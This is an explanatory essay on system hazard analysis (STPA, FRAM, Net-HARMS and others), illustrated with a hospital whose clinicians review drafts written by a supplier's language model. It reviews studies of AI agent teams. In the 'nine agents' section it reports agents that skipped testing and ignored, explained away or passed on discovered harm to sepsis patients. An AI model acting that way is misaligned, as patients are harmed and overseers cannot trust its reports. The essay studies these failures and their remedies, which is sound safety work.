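| Hospital managers | Supplier | Contract terms, payment | Release notes |
| Hospital managers | Clinicians | Review procedure, number of messages assigned | Messages answered per hour |
| Supplier | Model | Replaces the model, sets its standing instructions | The supplier's own test scores |
| Clinician | Model's drafts | Approves, corrects or discards | Text of the draft, patient's file |
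| Clinician | Patient's care | Sends advice | Patient's later messages |

A control action in this sense need not be obeyed; for example, patients ignore advice and suppliers break contracts. The table records only that somebody has a way to give a command or receive information, and the later steps cover what happens when these go wrong.

Leveson and Thomas note that merely drawing the structure can expose flaws, and this one has several. The supplier decides when to replace the model but never learns which drafts the hospital's clinicians had to correct. The managers set the review procedure without any measure of errors. Clinicians judge the drafts, but nobody tells them when the supplier has replaced the model.

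**Unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. For each control action, the analyst considers four possibilities: it is missing when needed, someone gives it when they should not, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The second possibility includes giving too much or too little of something, such as braking. For two of the hospital's control actions, the results might be:

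| Type | Clinician approves draft | Supplier replaces model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Clinician does not approve a correct draft when the patient needs an answer that day [H1] | Supplier does not replace a model that gives wrong doses [H1] |
| Given when it should not be | Clinician approves a draft that conflicts with the patient's record [H1] or contains another patient's details [H2] | Supplier installs a model whose errors the hospital's review does not catch [H1, H2] |
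| Wrong time or order | Clinician approves a draft after the patient has reported new symptoms that it does not address [H1] | Supplier installs a new model before the hospital has adapted its review procedure [H1] |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because approval is a single act | During a gradual changeover, two models run side by side for weeks and clinicians cannot tell which wrote a draft [H1, H2] |

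The first entry leads to neither of the hazards as first written, because a patient who gets no answer has not received wrong advice. Leveson and Thomas say that an unsafe control action that leads to no listed hazard often means the list is incomplete. The hospital can change hazard 1 to "a patient receives advice that is wrong for their condition, or receives it too late". Analysts go through the method more than once, and such corrections are a normal part of it.

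Each entry describes the real situation and leaves out what the controller believes. "Clinician approves a draft that they wrongly think is correct" would mix the unsafe act with one of its causes, and the team might then miss other causes. The analyst also ignores existing safeguards at this stage. A pharmacist might catch a wrong dose, but the hospital still wouldn't want the clinician to approve it. STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst does not debate how likely the pharmacist is to notice.

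Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, working backward from each unsafe control action to explain how it could happen. The controller may have broken down, followed a poor procedure, received a bad instruction from a higher-level controller, or acted on a false model of the process it controls. In one scenario for the hospital, a draft is approved even though it conflicts with the patient's record.

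For months, the model's mistakes have appeared in the opening lines of its drafts, usually because it misinterpreted the question. Clinicians have learned that a draft that starts well is nearly always right. On Monday, the supplier installs a new model that interprets questions more accurately but sometimes adds an unsuitable suggestion near the end. On Tuesday, a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, writes to ask about back pain. The draft correctly tells her to keep taking the warfarin, but its last paragraph recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin. The clinician reads the opening, assumes the rest is right and approves the draft. The patient takes ibuprofen for a week and is admitted to another hospital with internal bleeding.

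The clinician's belief about where mistakes occur was accurate on Friday but false by Monday, though the clinician had done nothing differently. This scenario contains three of the reasons Leveson and Thomas give for why a controller's belief might stay wrong. Some of the necessary feedback does not exist, since the screen looks the same whichever model wrote the draft. Some never reaches the clinician, because the supplier sends its release notes to the managers. The rest comes late, and the supplier may have replaced the model again by the time the other hospital reports the bleeding.

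In a second kind of scenario, the command is correct but the system carries it out badly. Suppose a clinician corrects a draft and presses "approve" during the changeover. The software restarts, generates the reply again with the new model, and sends that version. The clinician has made no mistake, so retraining clinicians would not help.

**Safety constraints.** The analyst can turn each unsafe control action into a rule for its controller, such as "clinicians must not approve a draft that conflicts with the patient's record". That rule alone does little, since the clinician in the scenario already meant to follow it. The scenarios lead to more useful constraints:

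- The supplier must not install a new model until the hospital has tested it on a range of its own messages and recorded what kinds of mistake it makes and where.
- Clinicians must know which model wrote a draft and how its mistakes differ from those of the last one.
- The hospital must detect errors in approved replies soon enough to act while the same model is in use.
- The software must send exactly the text that the clinician approved.
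- The hospital must be able to return to the previous model, or to answer messages without drafts.

Leveson and Thomas advise against specifying a solution too soon, so the second constraint does not specify a coloured banner or a training session. The hospital can compare these options later. The first constraint depends on the supplier's consent, which managers would have to secure in the contract.

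### What a replacement changes in the analysis

Little of this analysis depends on the model's internal workings. When the supplier installs a new model, the losses, the hazards and most of the control structure stay the same, and the unsafe control actions probably do too. The analyst does have to reconsider the scenarios, especially those that involve a belief about how the model usually behaves.

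The analysis is easier to update because each scenario refers to an unsafe control action, which refers to a hazard, which refers to a loss. If the supplier changes how the model reads patients' files, the analyst can follow the links from that feedback to the constraints that depend on it. *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* argues that this traceability lets engineers change a design while repeating as little of the earlier analysis as possible. A larger change, such as a new model that could order blood tests, would require more work, because the hospital would have to add a control action to the structure and take it through all the later steps.

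There is some evidence that STPA finds more than the classic methods do. Leveson applied it to TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and judged her analysis more complete than a high-quality fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had already made. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that the classic methods found, plus others, mostly involving software or interactions in which nothing failed. They say that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

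The cases with an undisclosed accident are the most persuasive, because they test the analysis against an event that happened. A longer list of scenarios is weaker evidence, since some of them may never matter. The method's developers also reported these results themselves. Engineers have nonetheless used STPA on aircraft, spacecraft, missile defence and civil infrastructure, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) considers whether the companies building the most capable AI should adopt it.

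### Reading a concept before anyone builds it

Early in a project, before there is a design, analysts may have only a concept of operations to work from. This document sets out in ordinary language what the system is for, who will take part and how they will work together. According to an old defence industry estimate, this is when engineers make 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions that affect safety. Changing those decisions later is expensive, and the team often adds backup equipment to a design it can no longer rethink.

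The usual early method, preliminary hazard analysis, lists hazards with their causes and effects and gives each a risk level. Fleming and Leveson examined one that a US government planning office had made for a new air traffic system. The causes listed included "human error" and "design flaw, coding error, software OS problem", and the suggested remedy for software error was extensive testing. None of this helps a designer choose between two designs, because it would apply to nearly any system with people and computers.

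Fleming's thesis *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015) proposed a method called STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which extracts a control structure from the document itself. For each passage, the analyst identifies who or what is acting and decides whether that actor is a controller, an actuator that carries out commands, a sensor that reports on the process, or the process under control. The analyst then works out exactly what the actor does in that role and explains the classification. Each passage supplies part of a control loop, and the analyst joins the loops into one structure.

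The analyst then looks for three kinds of problem. A safety responsibility may belong to nobody, or may conflict with another goal. A control loop may be incomplete, for example because a controller cannot act on the process or gets no feedback on how it has changed. Several controllers may direct the same process without coordinating, or may rely on different assumptions about it.

Fleming tried STECA on trajectory-based operations, a concept from the US Federal Aviation Administration's programme to modernise air traffic control. Each aircraft would follow a computed path that fixed its position at every moment from gate to gate. Air traffic controllers would have to keep aircraft on these paths and keep them apart. These duties can conflict when an aircraft has strayed and another now blocks its way back, because an instruction to return to the path endangers both. Fleming and Leveson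 derived a rule that separation always takes priority, in both procedures and software. They also derived a requirement that controllers' displays make the separation alert more prominent if it occurs at the same time as an alert that an aircraft has left its path.

The concept also had a coordination problem. Air traffic controllers would negotiate paths with both the pilots and the airline's dispatchers on the ground, and the pilots and dispatchers could also negotiate with each other. A crew might therefore receive two approved paths that conflicted. One option was to write more rules to keep the negotiations consistent. Fleming and Leveson preferred to change the structure, which takes little work while the system exists only on paper. For instance, the dispatchers' authority over a flight's path could end shortly before departure.

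The illustrative hospital might have started with a concept like this: "The supplier will keep the model up to date. Weekly monitoring of draft quality will take place. The hospital and the supplier may both adjust the model's instructions. Clinicians remain responsible for all replies." An analyst using STECA would find a problem in every sentence. The supplier updates the model with no feedback from the hospital. No one is assigned to do the monitoring or required to act on the results. Two organisations can change the same instructions without telling each other. Clinicians are responsible for the replies but have no say over the model or how many drafts they must read.

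There is less evidence for STECA than for STPA. Fleming and Leveson, who invented STECA, compare their results for a single concept with part of the official preliminary analysis of it. Their results are plainly more specific and more useful to a designer, but the comparison cannot show how many of their scenarios would have led to accidents, or whether another team would have found the same ones.

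The difference between STECA and STPA is smaller than it first appears, because both can be used early in design. In 2015, Fleming and Leveson described STPA as a method for more mature designs and STECA as a way to fill the gap before that stage. But Leveson later used STPA itself to produce safety requirements during concept development, and the 2018 STPA handbook says that analysts need only one controller, one control action and one controlled process to begin. STECA still adds a procedure for deriving a control structure from a prose description.

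### Systems that alter themselves

Some systems change their own behaviour while running. An autonomous car, for example, might adjust its electronic brake controller to suit the road, and a wrong adjustment could leave its brakes too weak. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended STPA to cover such systems. They divide each one into a managed system, which does the work (in the car, the brakes and their controller), and a managing system, which changes how the managed system does it. Earlier methods covered hazards caused by the managed system but not those the managing software could cause.

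Diemert and Weber provide a standard control structure that analysts can adapt. The managing system has four controllers, which monitor the managed system, analyse what they find, plan a change and carry it out. All four share a store of knowledge about the system, its surroundings and its goals. In STPA's terms, this store is a shared process model, so one false entry could mislead all four controllers.

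The analyst also classifies each adaptation by how much anyone can establish about its safety in advance. Suppose the hospital had software that could adapt the drafting system by itself:

- Type 0 adaptations do not affect any safety-critical function. The software enlarges the text on a clinician's screen.
- Type I adaptations come from a fixed set of options, each shown beforehand to be safe in all conditions. The software switches between two models that the hospital has approved for every kind of message.
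- Type II adaptations also come from a fixed set, but each is safe only under certain conditions, which the software must check first. It uses a faster model after confirming that a message is only about an appointment.
- Type III adaptations are open-ended, or nobody can show in advance that they are safe, so the system has to assess them while running. The software retrains the model every night on the clinicians' corrections.

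The classification determines what the analyst should examine. For the appointment messages, the important question is how the software might wrongly treat the condition as met. For example, a patient could ask to move an appointment and mention in passing that the chest pain has come back. The nightly retraining has no list of approved models, so the analyst has to examine the test that each new version must pass before morning.

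Replacing the model every six weeks resembles Type III, because the next model does not exist when the hospital does its analysis. It is not self-adaptation, though, since people at the supplier make the decision. The hospital also has more time to test a new version than it would if the software retrained overnight. Although it cannot analyse the next model in advance, it can decide which tests that model must pass, who runs them and who can refuse to install it.

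Diemert and Weber applied the extended method to three self-adaptive systems from the research literature and concluded that STPA was applicable to them. This shows that the method is feasible, in that an analyst can take such a system through the steps and derive safety requirements for both of its parts. The analysis is done at the design stage, and they leave aside the harder problem of having a system analyse its own hazards as it runs.

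### Long lists

STPA produces a lot of output. Kim reports 130 unsafe control actions and 976 loss scenarios for a subsea gas compression system, or about 7.5 scenarios per action. If the hospital found 30 unsafe control actions and the same ratio held, it would have 225 scenarios to reconsider every time the supplier replaced the model. The totals also depend on how finely the analyst divides the system, so a long list does not necessarily mean the system is dangerous.

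Leveson and Thomas reply that the results are easy to rank, because each one traces back to a loss and the stakeholders can rank the losses. This works when a system's losses differ greatly, as when one scenario kills passengers and another delays a satellite's measurements. It would help the hospital much less, because every entry in its table of unsafe control actions leads to hazard 1, and so to a patient's injury or death.

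Other researchers have therefore added ranking methods. Kim's study scored the results on three new criteria and set aside 38 of the unsafe control actions and 258 of the scenarios as much less critical. That still left 92 actions and 718 scenarios. In *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 318 unsafe control actions for electric air taxis that take off and land vertically, and gave 110 of them high priority. They ranked the actions before writing any loss scenarios, so that analysts could work on the most serious actions first.

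In their method, stakeholders including the British aviation regulator, an air traffic service, an aircraft operator and a company that manages landing sites split five losses into 20 degrees of severity and ranked them. Each unsafe control action takes the score of the worst outcome it could cause. If a landing site keeps an air taxi waiting in the air until its battery runs out, the action scores 20, the maximum, because everyone on board could die. The method then factors in how much influence the controller has in the system. Specialists separately score how critical, how controllable and how easy to detect the action is. Finally, a computer randomly varies the specialists' scores many times to show how much the ranking changes.

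El Badaoui and colleagues present this as a way to make the ranking more objective. The random variation does show whether a small disagreement between specialists would change the order, but not whether they all underrate the same danger. The severity scale also contains value judgements. It gives a complete loss of customer satisfaction 16 points and a minor injury 10, and an air taxi company and a passenger with a minor injury might disagree about that order. The method's clearest benefit is that it puts such choices in writing, so others can dispute them.

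### Where to draw the boundary

STPA covers only the control actions and feedback that someone has included in the control structure. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, meaning that they cover every way a given control action can be unsafe, but this doesn't guarantee that the analyst has thought of every control action. Yang, Di and colleagues, engineers who applied STPA to automated driving, call finding a suitable control structure one of the method's key challenges.

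The hospital's structure includes the supplier, managers, clinicians, the model and patients. It leaves out the pharmacy, the insurers who might start paying for each message, and the chatbots that patients use to write to the hospital. An analyst who relied only on the table could miss the false diagnosis of angina that began in a patient's chatbot.

Leveson and Thomas suggest drawing the system's boundary around whatever the designers can at least partly control. Everything else is the environment, about which the analyst assumes the worst. A nuclear engineer cannot control the wind, but can design the plant assuming the wind will blow toward the city. Similarly, the hospital cannot stop patients from using chatbots, but it can design its procedures assuming some messages will contain false diagnoses.

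Analysts can also widen the boundary. When Leveson applied STPA to Ontario's public water supply, she included management and government regulation as well as the technical equipment. Analysts often catch mistakes made inside the boundary at a later step. If they mislabel a control action as feedback, they will skip it in the third step but will probably find the same problem in the fourth, when they ask what happens if that feedback is missing.

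These replies work better for mistakes in the drawing than for ignorance of the world outside it. An analyst can assume the worst only about changes they know are possible. Everybody knows that wind changes direction, but the hospital's analyst may not have noticed that patients are using chatbots. A catalogue of areas of change can supply that knowledge, and the analyst can then check each entry against the control structure to see whose process model it would make false.

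## How can a hazard arise when nothing has failed?

An analyst using STPA looks for control actions that would be unsafe and works out how each could happen. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, starts from work that goes well. Its inventor, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, wanted to explain accidents in which every person and machine had performed about as usual. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) argues that work goes well and goes badly for much the same reason. No procedure covers every situation, and people are usually short of time or information, so they adjust how they work. These adjustments are approximate, but nearly all succeed. Occasionally several coincide and produce a far worse outcome than any one would have alone.

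Functional resonance is the noticeable variation that emerges when ordinary variations in several activities interact. The name comes from physics, where a small push repeated at the right frequency can make a structure swing wildly.

### Six aspects of a function

A FRAM model consists of functions, which are things that people, organisations or machines do to produce a result. Analysts describe the work as people actually do it, so they interview staff about their routines and ask few questions about errors. For example, they might ask how someone knows when to begin, or what happens when a colleague is away. They then describe each function by up to six aspects:

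- **Input:** what starts the function, or what it transforms.
- **Output:** the result.
- **Precondition:** what must be true before the function begins, although it does not start it.
- **Resource:** what the function needs or uses up while it runs.
- **Control:** what regulates the function, such as a procedure, a schedule or colleagues' expectations.
- **Time:** a deadline, a duration or a required order.

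Hollnagel's example is making a pot of instant noodles. A half-open lid is a precondition for pouring in the water, and "2–3 minutes" is a time aspect of waiting. Each aspect has to be the output of another function, so the analyst must ask where the "2–3 minutes" comes from, and adds the function "read the instructions". Free software marks any unconnected aspect in red. This check helps analysts notice what everyone takes for granted, but only if they have written down something that depends on it. The model stops at background functions, which the analyst assumes will stay constant during the activity.

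Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an aspect of the other. The analyst describes how each output might vary in timing (too early, on time, too late or never) and in precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). A precise output can steady the functions downstream, while an imprecise one needs checking or interpretation, which takes time from something else. For a particular scenario, the analyst then works out which couplings would be active and looks for variations that strengthen or dampen one another. Finally, the analyst proposes ways to monitor and manage the variation.

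By default, FRAM treats technology as stable, people as varying often and widely, and organisations as varying slowly but widely. Stability is a poor assumption for a language model that its supplier replaces every six weeks, and Hollnagel lets analysts drop that assumption when they have reason to.

### Three ordinary changes at the hospital

A small FRAM model of the illustrative hospital could have four functions:

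| Function | Input | Output | Other aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients write to the hospital | A symptom or question | Message | Control: how quickly the hospital answered last time |
| Model drafts a reply | Message | Draft | Resource: the patient's list of medicines |
| Managers assign drafts | Draft | Each clinician's queue | Control: target for reply times |
| Clinicians review drafts | Queue | Approved reply | Time: two hours a day for all messages |

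Suppose the old model drafted all its replies overnight, and patients waited two days for an answer. Because of the wait, each patient put everything into one message. Each clinician received 40 messages a day from 40 patients and had three minutes for each.

The supplier then installs a faster model that drafts a reply as soon as a message arrives. Managers send each draft to whichever clinician is free, and patients hear back within the hour. They begin to write as they would to a friend, a line or two at a time. The same 40 patients now send 120 messages, and the clinician has one minute for each.

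One morning, a patient who takes a diuretic for high blood pressure writes that she has been vomiting since the night before. The model drafts a reply recommending small sips of water and a phone call if the vomiting continues, and a clinician approves it. Forty minutes later she asks whether to take her water tablet as usual. The model reads only this message and her list of medicines, and drafts a reply telling her to take it as prescribed. A second clinician checks the dose against the list and approves the reply. People who are dehydrated from vomiting often need to pause a diuretic, because taking it can damage their kidneys.

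Each reply is a reasonable answer to its own message, and each person has worked normally. The hazard comes from how the parts of the system affect one another. Shorter messages make the drafts less precise, so each draft needs a longer review, but it gets a shorter one because there are more messages to handle. Shorter reviews also lead to quicker replies, which encourage patients to send even more fragments.

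An STPA analyst might have listed the second approval as an unsafe control action. The FRAM model also shows how a popular improvement in speed could make such approvals common, and it points to remedies outside the review itself. The hospital could combine each patient's messages into one draft every two hours, or add a precondition for approval that all of the patient's messages from that day are on the screen. It could also track messages per patient together with seconds per review, since managers might welcome either trend on its own.

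FRAM's *Prospective Analysis* explains that a FRAM analyst looks for the different ways a situation could develop, whereas an event tree assumes a path to an accident and estimates the chance that each step fails. A FRAM analysis doesn't produce a probability. Hollnagel says the method is mainly qualitative because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers.

### An airline control centre before a change

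An airline's operations control centre decides what to do when bad weather, a faulty aircraft or a missing crew disrupts the day's flights. In *System Hazard Analysis of a Complex Socio-Technical System*, Frost and Mo applied FRAM to the centre of a large international airline, which managed about 10,000 aircraft movements a month. Australia's air traffic service was about to impose new software for managing slots, the times at which aircraft may use busy airports and airspace. The airline planned a new team, Slot Control, to use the software.

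Frost and Mo modelled 21 functions and used guide words to take specialists through them twice. First, the specialists considered what would happen if an aspect of a function was early, delayed, absent, at the wrong rate, or specified too loosely or too tightly. Then they considered conditions such as time pressure, uncertain information, conflicting goals and fatigue. Frost and Mo then developed three scenarios.

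They found that Slot Control and the existing Operations Control team would both watch for late aircraft, using the same data but different software and for different purposes. Even if both teams worked properly, they could interpret the same delay differently and respond in conflicting ways.

A second problem was that Operations Control would depend more on Slot Control during busy periods, when Slot Control's inexperienced staff would be most likely to fall behind. If they did, Operations Control would suddenly have to take over the slot work with little training in the new software. If the centre issued a plan based on incomplete information, pilots, airport staff and air traffic controllers would have to catch the mistake, and their corrections would arrive late.

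Most of the predicted consequences were delay and expense, since other controls in the airline and the airspace would probably contain the danger. The analysis was quick, with two specialists checking the model in about an hour and a workshop taking two hours. Frost and Mo think traditional techniques alone would have missed some of these hazards, but they did not run another technique for comparison. They say the method needs further evaluation, and they expect FRAM to be less useful for detailed technical faults. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) includes guidance on FRAM for safety specialists.

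### Following one risk into the next task

FRAM relies heavily on the analysts' imagination. In 2018, Dallat, Salmon and Goode published a more prescriptive method, the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System, or Net-HARMS. Its first users ran camping, rafting and other guided outdoor trips. Dallat's doctoral thesis, *More than People, Equipment and Environment* (2018), found that risk assessments in this field concentrated on the guides, the equipment and the weather. They tended to miss risks from trip design and planning, which earlier studies had found to contribute to accidents.

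The analyst first breaks the whole activity into tasks, including planning and management, and draws a network that links related tasks. In the first pass, the analyst applies a standard list of risk modes to each task. For example, somebody might omit the task, do it inadequately or at the wrong time, or pass on wrong information or none. The analyst keeps the credible results, which are called task risks.

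On the second pass, the analyst assumes that a task risk has occurred, follows the links to neighbouring tasks, and applies the risk modes again. This identifies emergent risks, which exist only because of what happened in another task.

Suppose the illustrative hospital's supplier sends its notes on a new model a week late. That is a task risk. Sending the notes is linked to the managers' weekly check, in which they choose a sample of approved replies and look for errors. Without the notes, they sample the kinds of message that the old model got wrong. The new model handles these well, so the managers record a low error rate. The check is linked to the assignment of messages, and the low error rate reassures the managers, so they give each clinician more of them. The late notes have led to overworked clinicians, even though the managers followed their procedure at each step.

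The second pass can be laborious. With ten tasks, ten risk modes and three links from each task, the analyst considers 100 possibilities on the first pass and up to 3,000 on the second.

Dallat and colleagues used the method to predict risks on a five-day camping and rafting programme and compared them with accident data from the same field. They had predicted almost all the risks that featured in the accidents. As with the aviation catalogue of changes, this result is hard to judge without knowing how many of the predicted risks did not appear in the accident data.

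### Breaking the model on purpose

Analysts can also search a model for hazards by removing connections from it. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) represents a system as networks of tasks, of the people and machines that do them, and of the information they use. In the "broken-links" version, the analyst removes one connection at a time and works out what would happen if the information did not get through, though the person or machine at each end may be working perfectly.

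The "broken-nodes" technique uses Work Domain Analysis, which maps a system's purposes and the functions and objects that serve them. The analyst assumes that one item on the map, called a node, is missing or inadequate and traces the effects. At the hospital, one node might be "clinicians can answer messages without a draft". Nobody would notice on a normal day if clinicians lost this ability, but the hospital's plan for withdrawing a bad model depends on it.

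Researchers have tested how well people use these methods, usually by comparing their results with an expert's. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined STPA, broken links and Net-HARMS. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate validity. Their reliability, meaning how closely an analyst's results agreed when the analyst repeated the work, was also only weak to moderate. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

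*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) added FRAM to the comparison. STPA did best, finding the highest share of the benchmark's risks with the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But each method had a single analyst, so the result may reflect that person's skill.

Pooling several people's analyses seems to help. In Dallat, Salmon and Goode's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, individuals using Net-HARMS did poorly when compared with an expert analysis, but their combined results did much better. Specialists also judged that some of the "false alarms", which were risks absent from the expert analysis, might be credible risks that the experts had missed. All such tests have this limitation because their benchmark is itself a prediction. A hospital could still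 reasonably have three people do the analysis separately and then merge their lists.

### An aircraft that does not exist

*When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) applied the two breaking techniques to an uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Nobody had built such an aircraft, so the researchers modelled an "envisioned world" in which it was already in service, then broke the nodes and links of that model. An earlier conference paper, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), had reported on the Work Domain Analysis.

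Salmon and colleagues sorted the resulting risks into five categories. Sub-optimal performance means that an aircraft does its job badly. Goal alignment risks arise when a system's goals differ from those of the people responsible for it, and superintelligence risks arise when its abilities exceed theirs. Over-control is excessive control, and enfeeblement happens when people lose skills by depending on the machine. Weapons engineers have long experience with poor performance but very little with weapons that pursue their own goals.

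A study like this can show where an imagined system would need a control that nobody has designed, even if the analysts don't know how the AI works inside. It cannot show how likely the risks are, or whether a real aircraft would resemble the model. Some results also follow from the premises, since analysts who imagine a superintelligent machine will find risks from superintelligence. I find enfeeblement the most useful category because it depends least on the imagined technology. The hospital could face it with the models it already has, once it hires clinicians who have never answered a message without a draft.

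Such an aircraft also has no expert benchmark or accident record. Salmon acknowledges in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that methods of this general kind lack evidence of reliability and validity even for existing systems, and that few can predict behaviour.

### Nine agents and nobody in charge of safety

Experiments with groups of AI agents provide more direct evidence, because researchers can run the same task many times and change one feature of the group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000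 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

The agents had to choose between safety and cost because they could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14 people.

In each team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. In a second task, to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17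 for the other models. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on one task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Keeping to an assigned task is usually good behaviour in an AI agent, and in FRAM's terms each coder's output was acceptable, but no function had the safety of the whole program as its output.

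Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to about 4 points. Most of that reduction came from the attempts to fix harm, which are close to the outcome itself. Another Claude model identified these behaviours from the transcripts. It knew how each run had ended, but it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

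The trials of remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the team themselves. Peer review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models.

In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead restored testing and repair, while the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious generally. Together, the two measures brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent, though on the news task Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. Similar measures worked for teams writing consulting proposals. All the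 models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### When each person has an agent

The nine agents shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people while drawing on the same resource. It used 77 scenarios in four settings to compare a team, in which each user had an agent, with one coordinating agent that served everyone. The teams did worse overall in every setting.

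In one setting, a fully booked clinic, an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient in time, and rebook the person it displaced. When the facts about a patient's urgency came over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded in 56.9 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 92.6 per cent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 92.8 and 96.8 per cent. Splitting up the information had much the same effect as in the hospital example, where patients sent their symptoms in fragments.

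Missing information was only part of the problem. When the facts were scattered, at least one agent had all of them by the end in 80 per cent of the cases that teams of Claude Opus 5 agents missed. Agents with all the facts often booked a later day to avoid moving a routine patient. The teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent with clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator had scored 84.3 per cent without these instructions.

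In another setting, personal assistants placed a group order that included one user's particular request. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had it in view at checkout only 47 to 67 per cent of the time, because it could check out before the message arrived. Appointing a lead made almost no difference. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed Opus 5 orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, and 73.1 per cent met the request, compared with 45.5 per cent when they reran the orders without the block. In FRAM's terms, the block added a precondition. A lead did help in a setting where researchers' agents shared a computing budget and nobody was setting priorities, so the right remedy depends on which coupling causes the problem.

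Agents can also interfere with one another because they are too alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led similar agents to keep avoiding the less-crowded road. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average travel times under 60 minutes, but no agent did. People's habits differed more, which may have spread them between the roads, though the experiment did not isolate that cause. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested the effect of shared input more directly. Groups of nine agents used the available services better when each agent received a different number than when all received the same one, although two of the models chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions.

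Variation between people can protect against hazards as well as create them. Thirty clinicians who write their own replies will tend to overlook different things. If one model drafts replies for all of them, the same mistake can appear in all thirty queues the morning after an update.

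## How would anyone know that a hazard analysis is out of date?

Each analysis of the example hospital describes one model, one set of working habits and one level of workload. An update can immediately make part of that description false, and nothing in the document will show it. Redoing the analysis after every change keeps it current only if the analyst can finish before the supplier makes the next change.

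### How long an analysis stays current

Suppose the supplier installs a new model every *T* weeks, and the analyst starts work on the day of installation and needs *L* weeks to redo the analysis. For the first *L* weeks of each cycle, the hospital has only an analysis of an earlier model. Its analysis is therefore current for a share 1 − *L*/*T* of the time. If *L* is at least as large as *T*, the analysis is never current.

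On the hospital's six-week cycle, an analysis that takes two weeks is current for the remaining four weeks, or two-thirds of the time. An analysis that takes eight weeks is never current. If the hospital hired a second analyst, work on each model could start promptly and a report would arrive every six weeks, but each report would still come two weeks after its model had been replaced.

Early access would help more. If the supplier provides each model *N* weeks before installing it, and *N* is no greater than *L*, the analysis is current for 1 − (*L* − *N*)/*T* of the time. Four weeks' notice would make the eight-week analysis current for a third of the time. The analyst could also redo only the parts that the change affects. If that takes a quarter of the work, the update takes two weeks instead of eight. STPA's links between scenarios, control actions and hazards help with this, but the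 analyst still has to find out which parts the new model has made false.

### Writing down what has to stay true

A leading indicator is a sign, observable before an accident, that an assumption behind a system's safety no longer holds. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) adapted the idea from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army.

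Most companies that use leading indicators have looked for signs that would suit any plant, such as a maintenance backlog, small leaks, equipment failure rates or staff survey results. Leveson thinks decades of work on these have achieved little. A manager can't tell from a backlog of 400 jobs, for example, whether one of them is a repair to the valve that prevents an explosion. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, and none of them helped to predict the accident. The hospital's equivalents might be staff turnover, complaints and messages answered per hour, and all three could look normal in the week after an update that made the clinicians' reading habits dangerous.

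Leveson starts instead from the hazard analysis and asks what each control depends on. The designers of TCAS II, an aircraft collision warning system, planned for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They assumed traffic might reach that density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on this limit, so somebody has to monitor traffic density and have the calculations redone if it exceeds this limit.

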